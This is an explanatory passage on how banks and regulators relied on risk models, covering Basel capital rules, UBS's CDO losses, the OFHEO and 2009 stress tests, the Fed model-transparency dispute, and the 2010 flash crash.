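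The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators, writes standards that its members then put into national law. Its 1988 agreement required banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their assets, with lower weights for assets the committee considered safer. A 1996 amendment allowed banks, with their supervisor's approval, to use their own VaR models for the trading book, the assets they mean to resell. The basic capital requirement was at least three times the ten-day 99% VaR. The $1 billion portfolio above would need about $220 million of capital. But a $1 billion holding of a security whose price had moved by 0.02% a day would need $4.4 million, less than half of one percent of the holding.

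Basel II, agreed in 2004, extended the use of ratings and models to the rest of a bank's business. In its standardized approach, an AAA rating on a securitization reduced required capital to $1.60 per $100. More sophisticated banks could estimate each borrower's probability of default. Regulators put that estimate into the large-pool formula at the 99.9th percentile, with a correlation fixed at 0.15 for home loans. If a bank expected to lose 20% of a loan when the borrower defaulted, it needed about $2.00 of capital per $100 at a default probability of 1% and about $1.25 at 0.5%, before a small adjustment. Halving its estimate could therefore reduce a bank's required capital by more than a third, which gave it a reason to prefer optimistic models.

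### UBS and $50 billion of super-senior securities

The Swiss bank UBS wrote down about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, far more than most of its competitors. The bank's regulator, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, investigated and published a summary, *Subprime Crisis* (2008). The commission drew on UBS's internal inquiry and its own interviews, and concluded that UBS did not understand the size or nature of its exposure until the beginning of August 2007.

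UBS's largest losses came from the desk that created CDOs. It sold most of the slices but kept the super-senior ones, because few outside investors wanted their low interest. The desk could borrow cheaply within UBS and earn slightly more interest on the securities than it paid on the loan. At a difference of 0.1 percentage points, $1 billion of securities earns only $1 million a year, so the trade was worth doing only on a very large scale. By the start of the crisis UBS held $50 billion of super-senior CDOs, and it wrote down $21.7 billion on them. Almost all the other losses came from Dillon Read Capital Management, an in-house investment unit, and from a desk that had put the bank's spare cash into AAA asset-backed securities.

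UBS had VaR limits, stress tests, hedges and a risk department. The commission's report explains how a $50 billion position got past all of them:

- Staff treated an AAA rating on a CDO like an AAA rating on a company's or government's bonds. They did not allow for how suddenly losses could eat through the lower slices.
- They regarded the super-senior holdings as adding nothing to VaR, so the holdings did not appear in key risk reports. Most business lines had no ceiling on the face value of such positions.
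- Reports to senior management left out positions that counted as hedged. Some of these hedges covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses, or $20 million to $40 million on a $1 billion holding. For others, UBS relied on specialized bond insurers, which became less able to pay as the CDOs they had insured lost value.
- The executive board relied mainly on stress tests, which calculate a firm's losses in a specified bad scenario. UBS based the scenarios on historical statistics and had rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic.
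- The CDO desk believed that it could sell or hedge the $50 billion at short notice.

These errors reinforced each other. The rating reduced the VaR. The low VaR kept the holdings out of the reports and meant that UBS needed little capital for them. More recent price data would not have solved the problem, because a figure close to zero is still close to zero after an 80% increase. A total of the securities UBS owned would have been more informative than the model.

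Several people at UBS came close to stopping the build-up. The bank's mortgage analysts published warnings about the subprime market in 2007 and questioned whether models could value the securities properly. Internal auditors told a risk committee that AAA-rated CDOs could deteriorate quickly. The committee ordered a detailed review of the investment bank's positions, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun. In March 2007 the committee rejected firm balance-sheet limits for the time being. The fixed-income business bought and kept more super-senior CDOs in the second quarter, and its managers considered asking for higher risk limits.

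Even the analysts who expected trouble in subprime mortgages did not expect AAA-rated securities to suffer. Anyone who wanted to override the model would have had to argue that the rating, the VaR figure and the stress tests were all wrong. But the VaR figure and the stress tests used assumptions that depended on the rating, so they did not independently confirm it.

### Firms that questioned the numbers

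The Senior Supervisors Group compared firms that took large unexpected losses with firms that largely avoided them. Both groups relied on value at risk (VaR), but they used it differently.

Firms that had done better by the end of 2007 tended to doubt the ratings on complex securities and had their own staff examine the underlying loans. A few had built models to value their super-senior holdings before the third quarter of 2007, which gave them time to sell those holdings or buy protection against losses on them. When trading thinned, some of these firms ordered a desk to sell part of a position to find out what buyers would pay. They also watched for disputes with trading partners over the value of collateral, since a dispute could mean that their own prices were out of date.

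The more successful firms measured the same position in several ways, sometimes including its full face value before hedges, which requires no assumptions about correlation or liquidity. They also shared information between departments. Some used default rates from their consumer lending businesses to decide how many mortgage securities to hold for CDOs. At some firms, concerns reached senior managers in the summer of 2006, when protection was still cheap, up to a year earlier than at other firms.

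Firms with larger losses took what the group called a "mechanical" approach, accepting their main risk system's estimates without checking them against other tools or expert judgement. Some had no long price history for super-senior CDOs, so they used the volatility of top-rated corporate bonds. This was a poor substitute because a highly rated company usually gets into trouble for reasons specific to it, while a CDO is most exposed to shocks that affect many borrowers at once. A super-senior slice also becomes more sensitive to each further default as losses use up the slices below it. Some firms continued to value these slices at or near face value even as the mortgages behind them visibly deteriorated.

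The comparison suggests that checking a model against actual trades, raw position sizes and other departments' knowledge can prevent large losses, but it is far from a controlled test. The group studied eleven firms without naming which had which results, and it relied largely on interviews in November 2007, after the losses were known. A firm that had avoided CDOs for unrelated reasons could look prudent in hindsight. The study also ended before the worst of the crisis in 2008, so some firms that looked good in it may have lost heavily later.

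### Models, incentives or organisation

Some of the blame clearly belongs to the models. The FCIC, the commission Congress set up to investigate the crisis, concluded that the models behind CDOs "proved tragically wrong" when the housing market fell. But the Senior Supervisors Group found that firms with similar tools had very different results, which is evidence against blaming the models alone. VaR also doesn't explain why people at UBS rejected harsher stress scenarios that others had proposed.

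Another explanation is incentives. The FCIC notes that CDO managers, underwriters, rating agencies and insurers all earned fees based on the dollar volume of securities sold. Raiter, a former S&P executive, said the agency's management would not pay to update its mortgage model because S&P already dominated the market and a better model would not bring in more revenue. According to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, a Risk.net summary of the bank's own 2008 report, pay at UBS rewarded short-term profits, and the bank based its VaR and stress tests on five years of fairly good growth.

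However, the claim that incentives led bankers to knowingly sell bad securities fits the UBS case poorly. Bankers who knew that super-senior CDOs were dangerous would have had good reason to sell them rather than keep them. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that managers had taken incalculable risks just to earn higher bonuses, or that risk-control staff had recognised the danger and "deliberately turned a blind eye". Managers' reports to their superiors remained optimistic until mid-2007, and the bank had even invested its emergency cash in AAA securities that it later could not sell at acceptable prices.

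The commission's finding of no evidence of deliberate blindness deserves some weight, but the commission was not disinterested, because it had supervised UBS while the position grew. It acknowledged that supervisors had also failed to see the risk in time, and its full report is confidential. The finding also doesn't rule out that people examined bad news about a profitable business more critically than good news. The rest of each CDO was hard to sell unless banks kept the super-senior slices, so an analyst who questioned those slices was questioning the whole business.

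Macroresilience's *Amar Bhide on "Robotic Finance"*, a blog post responding to the economist Amar Bhidé, explains how this can happen without bad faith. Assessing mortgages with a standard model costs much less than having people examine them. During a long calm period, firms that use the cheaper method earn more, and the loss of flexibility does not show until a crisis. The post offers no data, but its argument is consistent with many banks making the same mistake at once.

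Both supervisors' reports emphasise weak organisation as the explanation. UBS did not respond quickly to the auditors' warning, approved some hedges only after it had acquired the securities, and did not tell senior managers its total subprime exposure. Supervisors have a reason to stress such problems, because they can order a bank to change its committees and reports more easily than they can change how the industry pays people. Still, the organisational failures matter most for delegating decisions to models, because UBS could no longer override its model once its reports stopped showing managers the position. Incentives probably help explain why nobody pressed to restore that information while the business was making money.

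### Limits on internal models since 2008

The Basel Committee has since reduced banks' freedom to set their capital with their own models. In 2009 it required banks to include a second VaR figure, calculated from a period of financial stress, in their trading-book capital. Its later trading-book rules replace VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. For the $1 billion portfolio with normal returns, expected shortfall is about $23 million, almost the same as the 99% VaR. For the trader who sells insurance against a rare event, it is about $40 million, although VaR was zero. The later rules also bar internal models for securitizations in the trading book, so a bank with UBS's holdings would have to use the standardized method.

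Under a further reform, agreed in 2017, the risk-weighted assets of a bank that uses its own models must be at least 72.5% of the figure the standardized methods produce. If the capital requirement is $100 million under the standardized methods and $50 million under the bank's models, the bank must hold at least $72.5 million.

Standardized methods have drawbacks too. The Bank of England describes the standardized approach to trading risk as simpler than internal models but says it typically requires more capital. A common formula can also treat quite different positions alike, and it gives every bank the same reason to favour positions whose risk it underestimates. This is a version of Allen's worry about many firms relying on the same few programs. Internal models allow more variety, although before 2008 the banks' shared dependence on ratings removed much of it.

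National authorities are still putting the reforms into effect. Britain's main package starts on 1 January 2027, but Regulation Tomorrow's *Implementation of Basel 3.1* (2026) reports that regulators delayed the new rules for internal trading-risk models until 1 January 2028. Banks with permission to use their existing models may keep using them until then. The European Commission postponed the EU's new trading-book rules for a second time, to 1 January 2027, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels to postpone market risk prudential requirements under Basel III* (2025).

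American regulators proposed going further in March 2026. The largest banks would no longer calculate capital from their own models and would instead use a single set of standardized methods (Orrick, 2026). Other banks could opt in, according to the Federal Reserve's *Fact Sheet on Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026). Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) point out in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that the regulators set no deadline for banks to comply, which makes it harder for risk departments to get money for the work. On 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected the central bank to approve the final rules that month, Schroeder reported for Reuters in *Bowman* (2026).

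## Two American stress tests: Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and the large banks in 2009

UBS and its competitors supplied the risk estimates that determined how much capital they had to hold, which gave them a reason to prefer low estimates. A regulator that runs the model has no such motive, but its model can still be wrong. American regulators ran two important stress tests in the 2000s. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the companies at the centre of the country's mortgage market, passed the first in every quarter until the government had to rescue them. Officials devised the second for 19 large banks in early 2009, and it was widely credited with calming the banking panic.

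### A ten-year scenario for two mortgage companies

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee securities that pass on borrowers' payments. By June 2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans. The two companies could borrow cheaply because investors assumed that the government would back them.

A 1992 law created a regulator for the two companies, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and set two capital requirements. One was a fixed minimum of 2.5% of the assets on a company's books plus 0.45% of the mortgages it guaranteed for others. The other came from a stress test. Each company had to hold enough capital to survive ten years of bad conditions, plus 30% for management and operational risks. The test was a binding rule, and Congress wrote part of the scenario into the law. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The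 Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, describe how it worked:

1. Interest rates move for a year and then stay at the new level for nine. If the ten-year Treasury yield had averaged 5% over the previous nine months, it would fall to 2.5% in one version of the scenario and rise to 8.75% in the other.
2. Credit losses resemble the worst regional record that OFHEO could find. The law specified loans from at least two consecutive years, in neighbouring states with at least 5% of the population. OFHEO chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984, and had house prices follow the path of the surrounding region from 1984 to 1993.
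3. A statistical model estimates the chance that each group of mortgages will default or be repaid early in each quarter.
4. OFHEO applies the model to the mortgages the company has now, subtracts losses from income over the ten years and converts the result into a capital requirement. The worse of the two interest-rate versions counts.

The model in step 3 was a multinomial logit, a standard method for estimating the probabilities of competing outcomes. A loan's chance of default in a quarter is eᵈ / (1 + eᵈ + eʳ), where d and r are scores for default and early repayment. Each score is a sum of coefficients for the loan's characteristics, such as its age and its size relative to the value of the house. The default coefficient was 0.233 for loans above 90% of the house's value and −1.150 for loans of up to 60%. The difference is 1.383, so loans above 90% were about four times (e^1.383) as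 likely to default as loans of up to 60%, other things being equal. OFHEO estimated these coefficients from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated them.

The rule took effect in the third quarter of 2002, after almost a decade of preparation. That year the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag concluded, in a paper that Fannie Mae published, that the risk of insolvency was "effectively zero" if the companies met the standard. Both companies reported meeting it in all 24 quarters to June 2008, although Fannie Mae's corrected accounts later showed that its capital in 2003 was almost exactly at the required level. The test required very little capital. Freddie Mac's requirement under the test stayed below 2% of assets from 2003 to 2007, while its fixed minimum was between 3% and 4.5%. On 6 September 2008 the government took control of both companies, and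 the Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

### What went wrong in the model, the scenario and the loan book

Frame and colleagues rebuilt the credit part of the test for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. They first gave OFHEO's model the actual path of house prices and interest rates, so any error had to come from the model rather than from a failure to foresee the housing bust. The model predicted that about 0.5% of the loans would default within two years. The actual rate was about 2.0% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008.

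Re-estimating the same model every quarter, on the latest seven years of data, roughly halved the errors after 2006 because the old coefficients had become badly outdated. By the end of 2008, the new estimates put the default risk of loans above 90% of the house's value at 16 times that of the smallest loans, up from four times. Adding other variables improved the forecasts further, and local unemployment and county-level house prices helped most. Borrowers' credit scores and missing income documents added little, although they feature heavily in accounts of the housing boom.

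The house-price path was a separate problem. In the scenario, prices fell by 11% from peak to trough, while the national index actually fell by almost 18%. The scenario also began with ten quarters in which prices rose by about 2% in total, so it was mildest in the first few years of a new mortgage, when default is most likely.

The table shows when each version of the test would have required more capital than the 0.45% minimum for guarantees, and how much it would have required when the government stepped in.

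| Default model | Above 0.45% with OFHEO's house prices | Above 0.45% with actual house prices after 2006 | Required in Q3 2008 with OFHEO's house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Q3 2008 | Q4 2007 | 0.51% |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Q4 2007 | almost a year earlier | 1.7% |
| Re-estimated, with more variables | Q2 2007 | Q3 2006 | 3.7% |

The original version gave a warning only in the quarter in which the companies failed. Either re-estimating the model or assuming a realistic fall in house prices would, on its own, have brought the warning forward by three quarters. Using the best model and assuming the realistic fall would have given two years' notice. In dollar terms, on roughly $3.9 trillion of these mortgages, 0.51% is about $20 billion and 3.7% is about $144 billion.

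Some of this relies on hindsight. Nobody in 2002 could have known the path of house prices after 2006, and Frame and colleagues chose their extra variables after the crisis had shown which ones mattered. They do not blame OFHEO for choosing a milder fall in prices, since a test severe enough to rule out every failure could cost more than it saves, but they do criticise the scenario for starting with rising prices. Re-estimating the existing model needed no foresight, so the failure to do it is the clearest mistake.

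The third fault, which better numbers would not have fixed, was that the test assumed "no new business" and so covered only loans the companies already had. More than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not include them. Even the best version in the table implies that the companies could have survived the same bust two years earlier with no capital at all, which Frame and colleagues find implausible. In 2002, Congress's audit office had advised against including future loans because any assumption about them would be "inherently speculative".

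As a result, even the improved test shows nothing wrong for years and then requires a lot of capital within a few quarters. A company facing that requirement in 2007 would have had to sell shares quickly, raise its fees or guarantee fewer mortgages. Any of these could have made home loans scarcer while house prices were falling. An earlier warning would have reduced this danger but not removed it.

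### A model that anyone could run

The 1992 law required OFHEO to put the test through public notice and comment, publish it, and specify it in enough detail for anyone with the data to apply it. In 1999 OFHEO's acting director, Mark Kinsey, told Congress that the model "can't be a black box" and that the companies had to be able to anticipate their capital requirements. The agency published every equation and parameter.

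To change a parameter, OFHEO therefore had to propose a new rule, answer comments, clear the rule with other agencies and publish it again. It had issued proposals for the original rule in 1996 and 1999 before completing it in 2001. Publication also let the companies see which risks the formula missed, and gave them little reason to invest in improving their own risk models. Frame and colleagues conclude that full disclosure turned the test into a compliance exercise.

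Disclosure was one obstacle to changing the model, and OFHEO's political weakness was another. The agency depended on Congress for its budget every year, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. While OFHEO was investigating Fannie Mae's accounts, the agency's initial 2005 budget came with the condition that its director be replaced before it could spend the money. A regulator this weak might have left the model unchanged even if it had been secret. The two obstacles probably reinforced each other, because the published formula let the companies work out what any proposed change would cost them and whom to lobby about it.

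OFHEO could also act outside the formula. After the accounting problems, it made both companies hold 30% more capital than the fixed minimum. It reduced this surcharge to 20% in early 2008, when house prices were already falling and the stress test still showed ample capital.

Frame and colleagues could rebuild the model and find its faults only because OFHEO had published all of it. This was one clear benefit of publication, but it came too late for taxpayers.

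### The test of 19 banks

In February 2009 the Treasury announced that every American banking group with more than $100 billion in assets would undergo a simultaneous stress test, the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program. The 19 groups held about two-thirds of the banking system's assets. According to Liberty Street Economics (2011), a New York Fed blog, investors did not know what some assets were worth, which banks held them or how the government would treat a bank without enough capital.

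Supervisors looked two years ahead under two scenarios. The baseline followed the consensus forecast. In the more adverse one, the economy shrank by 3.3% in 2009 and did not grow in 2010, unemployment reached 8.9% and house prices fell another 22% in 2009 alone. The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) explains how they reached each bank's result:

1. Supervisors sent the banks a range of likely loss rates for each type of loan, which they had derived from past losses and statistical models.
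2. Each bank estimated its own losses and earnings. It could depart from the ranges if it produced evidence.
3. Supervisors challenged these estimates, asked for detailed data on borrowers, regions and loan ages, and compared the answers with independent benchmarks. They then made their own estimates.
4. They calculated how much capital the bank would have left at the end of 2010. It needed common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first, of at least 4% of its risk-weighted assets, and a broader measure of capital of at least 6%.

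Suppose a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and $5 billion of common equity. If it loses $8 billion in the adverse scenario and earns $4 billion, it ends with $1 billion. It needs $4 billion, so its shortfall is $3 billion.

More than 150 supervisors, economists and other specialists from three agencies worked on the test. They examined all the banks at once, so they could tell when one bank's estimates were implausible compared with the others'. Some of their final figures for the adverse scenario were above the suggested ranges and some were below.

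| Type of loan | Suggested two-year loss rate | Final estimate for the 19 banks |
|---|---|---|
| First mortgages | 7–8.5% | 8.8% |
| Second mortgages and home-equity loans | 12–16% | 13.8% |
| Business loans | 5–8% | 6.1% |
| Commercial property | 9–12% | 8.5% |
| Credit cards | 18–20% | 22.5% |

The models were therefore advisory, and officials settled the results by judgement. The officials' task was also easier than OFHEO's in one respect, because they built the test for a single use, with current data, and did not need it to stay accurate for six years.

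The supervisors published the results bank by bank on 7 May 2009, although they normally keep examinations confidential. In the adverse scenario, losses were $599 billion and the loss rate on loans was 9.1%, higher than in the worst two years of the 1930s. Nine banks had enough capital. The other ten had been $185 billion short at the end of 2008, but asset sales, conversions of other securities into common equity, and better earnings had since reduced the gap to about $75 billion. Bank of America needed $33.9 billion of this and Wells Fargo $13.7 billion.

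These banks had a month to write a plan and six months to carry it out. If private investors would not supply the money, a bank could apply to sell the Treasury preferred shares convertible into common equity. The government already held $216 billion of preferred shares in the 19 groups.

### Did the test or the public money calm investors?

Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, looked for the answer in the share prices of the 18 tested banks that traded publicly. They used data from July 2006 to June 2007 to estimate how each bank's shares normally moved with an index of financial companies. A bank's abnormal return is the difference between its actual return and the return predicted from that relationship. They added up these abnormal returns over three trading days around each of four events. The table gives simple averages.

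| Event in 2009 | Banks with a shortfall | Other tested banks |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement of the test, 9–11 February | −1.2% | −1.3% |
| Clarification of its consequences, 23–25 February | +24.6% | +1.9% |
| Publication of the method, 23–27 April | −3.9% | +3.2% |
| Publication of the results, 6–8 May | +12.8% | +3.1% |

Weighting the banks by market value reduces the two large gains to 16.8% and 10.1%, and turns the weaker banks' April loss into a small gain.

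The largest market reaction by far came in late February, before supervisors had any results to report. That week Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, told Congress that he saw no reason to nationalise banks, and the Treasury published its terms for providing capital. Weaker banks' shares jumped while stronger banks' shares hardly moved, so investors already had a good idea which banks were weak. This is good evidence for the objection that the promise of public support, rather than the test itself, reassured investors. The cost of insuring the weaker banks' debt against default also fell, by 0.29 to 0.45 percentage points relative to the stronger banks. Peristiani and colleagues take this as a sign of relief about nationalisation, since the terms of new capital mattered mainly to shareholders. Frame and colleagues call the Treasury's offer critical to the test's credibility.

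Public money on its own had not ended the panic, though. The Treasury had been putting capital into banks since 2008 without examining them as closely, and the shares of the weaker ones still dropped sharply in January 2009. Investors also seem to have learned something new from the May results. Forecasters had expected a total shortfall of $100 billion to $200 billion, so the actual figure of $75 billion was good news. Banks whose shortfalls were larger by 1% of assets had returns about one percentage point lower, after allowing for what investors had expected.

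That last finding is fragile. It comes from 18 banks and disappears without an adjustment for expected shortfalls. The researchers had no direct measure of these, so they used each bank's share-price jump in February. The study also compares banks with other financial companies, so it cannot show how much the test helped the financial system as a whole. The economic outlook was improving at the time anyway.

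The stress test results and the Treasury's offer of capital probably depended on each other. Supervisors who find a large capital shortfall at a bank and have no way to fill it are under pressure to report a smaller one, and investors know this. With the Treasury's offer in place, the supervisors could publish a $33.9 billion shortfall without starting a run on the bank. Investors could use the published figures to estimate how much capital each bank would have to raise and how far their shares might be diluted. The episode doesn't show that a stress test would calm a panic without a government able and willing to pay.

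### The dispute over publishing the Federal Reserve's models

The Federal Reserve has run stress tests every year since 2011. Since 2020 a large bank's result has determined its stress capital buffer, an extra layer of required capital. The one-off exercise of 2009 has thus become more like OFHEO's rule, with the important difference that the Federal Reserve did not publish its models in full.

Bank lobby groups sued in December 2024. They complained that opaque models produced volatile capital requirements (Hintze, 2026). In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish its equations, variables and assumptions for public comment. Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, regretted that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

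Michael Barr, a governor who had worked at the Treasury during the 2009 test, opposed the plan. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) warned that it could turn the test into an "ossified exercise" that gives "illusory comfort". He argued that banks could arrange their portfolios to suit the published models, and that the models would become less conservative. Frame and colleagues describe much the same problem at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

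In February 2026 the Federal Reserve kept the banks' existing capital buffers in place until 2027. Bowman said it could first use public feedback to "correct any deficiencies in our supervisory models" (RegReport, *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests*, 2026). Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, objected that the comment process was already making the tests stagnate, since banks would keep buffers that did not reflect their latest risks. In the June test, according to Campbell (2026) in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, the banks' combined capital fell by less than in any year since 2020, so the freeze probably kept the average buffer higher than new calculations would have.

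The Federal Reserve adopted the reforms on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will invite comment every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models. From 2028 it will average each bank's last two results, so a bank whose results called for a buffer of 3% one year and 7% the next would need 5%. The Federal Reserve expects averaging to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn). Averaging makes it easier for banks to plan, but it delays part of the response when risks rise quickly, as they did at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2007.

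OFHEO's history supports Barr's warning but does not settle the matter. Unlike OFHEO, the Federal Reserve does not depend on Congress for its budget, and it writes a new scenario each year instead of taking one from an old law. Public comment may also help it find mistakes that its own staff have missed. Much depends on which changes count as material. If the Federal Reserve has to seek comment every time it re-estimates a model on new data, it could fall behind as OFHEO did. It could avoid this by publishing its re-estimation procedure in advance and letting the coefficients change each year. Outsiders could still check that it had followed the procedure. New variables, or a new kind of loan, would still have to wait for comment.

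Another option, which Barr has suggested, is to separate capital requirements from the test results, as Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025) describes. Supervisors could then revise a model or try an unusual scenario without immediately changing any bank's requirement. But the test would become advisory, and a bad result would raise a bank's capital only if supervisors chose to act on it.

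## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Officials testing the 19 banks in 2009 had weeks to question a model's figures, but in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, programs traded so fast that people had almost no chance to intervene. That afternoon the main American share indices, already down more than 4% from the day before, fell another 5–6% within minutes. One automated system deepened the fall and another helped stop it, after which the indices rebounded almost as quickly as they had fallen.

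CFTC and SEC staff published a joint report on the crash on 30 September 2010. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* includes both that report and their preliminary findings. The joint report drew partly on an early version of *The Flash Crash*, a study by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, and the study quotes the report at length, so neither independently confirms the other.

### A selling program with no limit on price or time

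The crash began at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) in the market for E-minis, futures contracts on the S&P 500 index that trade only electronically. Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled investors, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it owned against a further fall. ThinkAdvisor's *Flash Crash Panel Meets to Review CFTC-SEC Report* (2010) identifies the seller as Waddell & Reed. The company used an execution algorithm, a program that divides a large order into many small ones. It set the program to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the order was filled.

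Linking sales to volume is usually cautious, because heavy trading normally means plenty of buyers, and the program slows down when the market goes quiet. But volume includes every trade, even when fast traders pass the same contract among themselves. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands k times within the same minute, counting the first sale. If the program sells S contracts in one minute, it sells 0.09 × (10,000 + k × S) in the next.

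| Minute | Sales if k = 1 | Sales if k = 6 | Sales if k = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,386 | 1,872 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,648 | 2,922 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,790 | 4,056 |
| 5 | 989 | 1,867 | 5,280 |

Other investors trade the same amount in all three columns. At k = 6, the program's sales level off at about 1,960 a minute, twice the rate at k = 1. If k is above 11.1 (1 divided by 0.09), sales keep growing until the order runs out.

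*High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* (Kyle, 2014), by one of the study's co-authors, argues that this combination of a volume target and "hot potato" trading sped up the actual sale. The industry association FIA reports that E-mini volume between 2:30 and 3:00 p.m. was ten times the average, so a 9% target meant selling about ten times as fast as in an average half hour. The program finished in roughly 20 minutes. The joint report notes that the company had made a sale of this size before, using manual trading and algorithms that factored in price and time as well as volume. That time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

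### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

High-frequency traders were among the first to buy from the program. Longer-term investors and arbitrageurs also bought. At the same time, the arbitrageurs sold shares or units of SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500. These sales carried the selling pressure into the stock market, as index arbitrage had in 1987.

From about 2:41 p.m. the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had accumulated, and the futures fell by about 3% in four minutes. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, almost half of the market's volume, but together bought only about 200 more than they sold. By 2:45:28 the selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At that moment the CME's computers stopped trading for five seconds,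 and the futures began to recover soon afterwards.

Many individual stocks kept falling. The firms that normally quote prices for them had set their programs to pause after an unusually large move so that staff could check the data and the firm's position. Some firms resumed with worse prices or smaller quantities, and a significant number withdrew altogether. As a result, investors' sell orders, including many small investors' stop-loss orders, had almost no buyers.

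Some of these orders reached stub quotes, which dealers posted very far from the market price only to meet a formal duty to quote at all times, without expecting anyone to trade at them. Some shares traded for a penny or less, and others for as much as $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop, and most securities were trading at normal prices again.

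### The five-second pause

The CME designed its pause, which it calls stop logic, to prevent chains of stop-loss orders, in which each sale lowers the price enough to trigger the next. The exchange's computer suspends trading for five seconds if such a chain would move the price beyond a set range. For the E-mini, the range was 6 index points, about half a percent, in either direction. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets the price at which trading restarts.

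The selling program was still running when trading resumed at 2:45:33 p.m. It sold its remaining 40,000 contracts by about 2:51, nearly three times as fast as before the pause, yet prices rose. The rate of selling cannot by itself explain how prices moved. Buyers had now returned, and the five-second pause had given them a chance to place orders before the price moved again.

The timing is good evidence that the pause helped, but prices had already fallen far enough to attract bargain hunters and might have recovered without it. According to FIA, the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal, but the number of waiting orders remained much lower than before. A committee advising the two regulators thought the pause had worked well. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported the committee's warning that five seconds might not be enough after a major news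 event.

### Did the large order cause the crash?

The CME rejected the regulators' emphasis on one customer's order. In its reply (quoted in the blog Misunderstood Finance, 2010), the exchange pointed out that the 75,000 contracts made up 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the order was running. It argued that market sentiment had turned well before the order, and that the company's selling was legitimate and ordinary.

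The mood had indeed turned, and Chilton too saw "no one culprit". But the 9% figure is weak evidence, because the company had set the program to stay at that share. The program would have sold about 9% of volume however much it disrupted the market, and much of that volume came from the same contracts being traded repeatedly. Net sales are more informative. Kirilenko and colleagues calculate that, while prices were falling, investors building up a position for the day sold 33,944 more contracts than they bought. The program sold about 35,000 over almost the same period, so without it these investors' purchases and sales would have roughly balanced. The order is therefore hard to dismiss as a small part of the day's trading, though this does not prove that it caused the crash, since both buyers and other sellers might have acted differently without it.

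There was also a dispute about how aggressively the program sold. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program never placed orders that would execute immediately against waiting bids, which would make it a fairly patient seller. But according to Kirilenko and colleagues, the economists Menkveld and Yueshen studied the program's trades and found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which execute at once at the best available price.

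### What the high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every regular E-mini trade during stock market hours from 3 to 6 May, from more than 15,000 accounts. They used the first three days to identify intermediaries, meaning accounts that bought and sold all day but held few contracts relative to how many they traded. They classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the other intermediaries, about 190 on an average day, as market makers.

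Neither the high-frequency traders nor the market makers could have absorbed the sale of 75,000 contracts. On all four days, the high-frequency traders' combined position stayed within about 4,000 contracts and the market makers' within 1,500. The order needed buyers willing to hold the contracts for longer, and such buyers take time to arrive.

To find out whether the intermediaries had changed their behaviour during the crash, the economists estimated the following equation for each group:

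Δyₜ = α + φ × Δyₜ₋₁ + δ × yₜ₋₁ + β₀ × Δpₜ + β₁ × Δpₜ₋₁ + … + β₂₀ × Δpₜ₋₂₀ + εₜ

Here yₜ is the number of contracts the group holds in second t, Δyₜ is the change in that number, Δpₜ is the change in price and εₜ is the part the equation leaves unexplained. A negative δ means the group tends to reduce a position after building it up. A positive β₀ means it buys while the price is rising and sells while it is falling. The high-frequency traders had a positive β₀ and the market makers had a negative one. While prices fell on 6 May, only one of the high-frequency traders' coefficients on price changed significantly, but the relationship between the market makers' holdings and prices shifted clearly.

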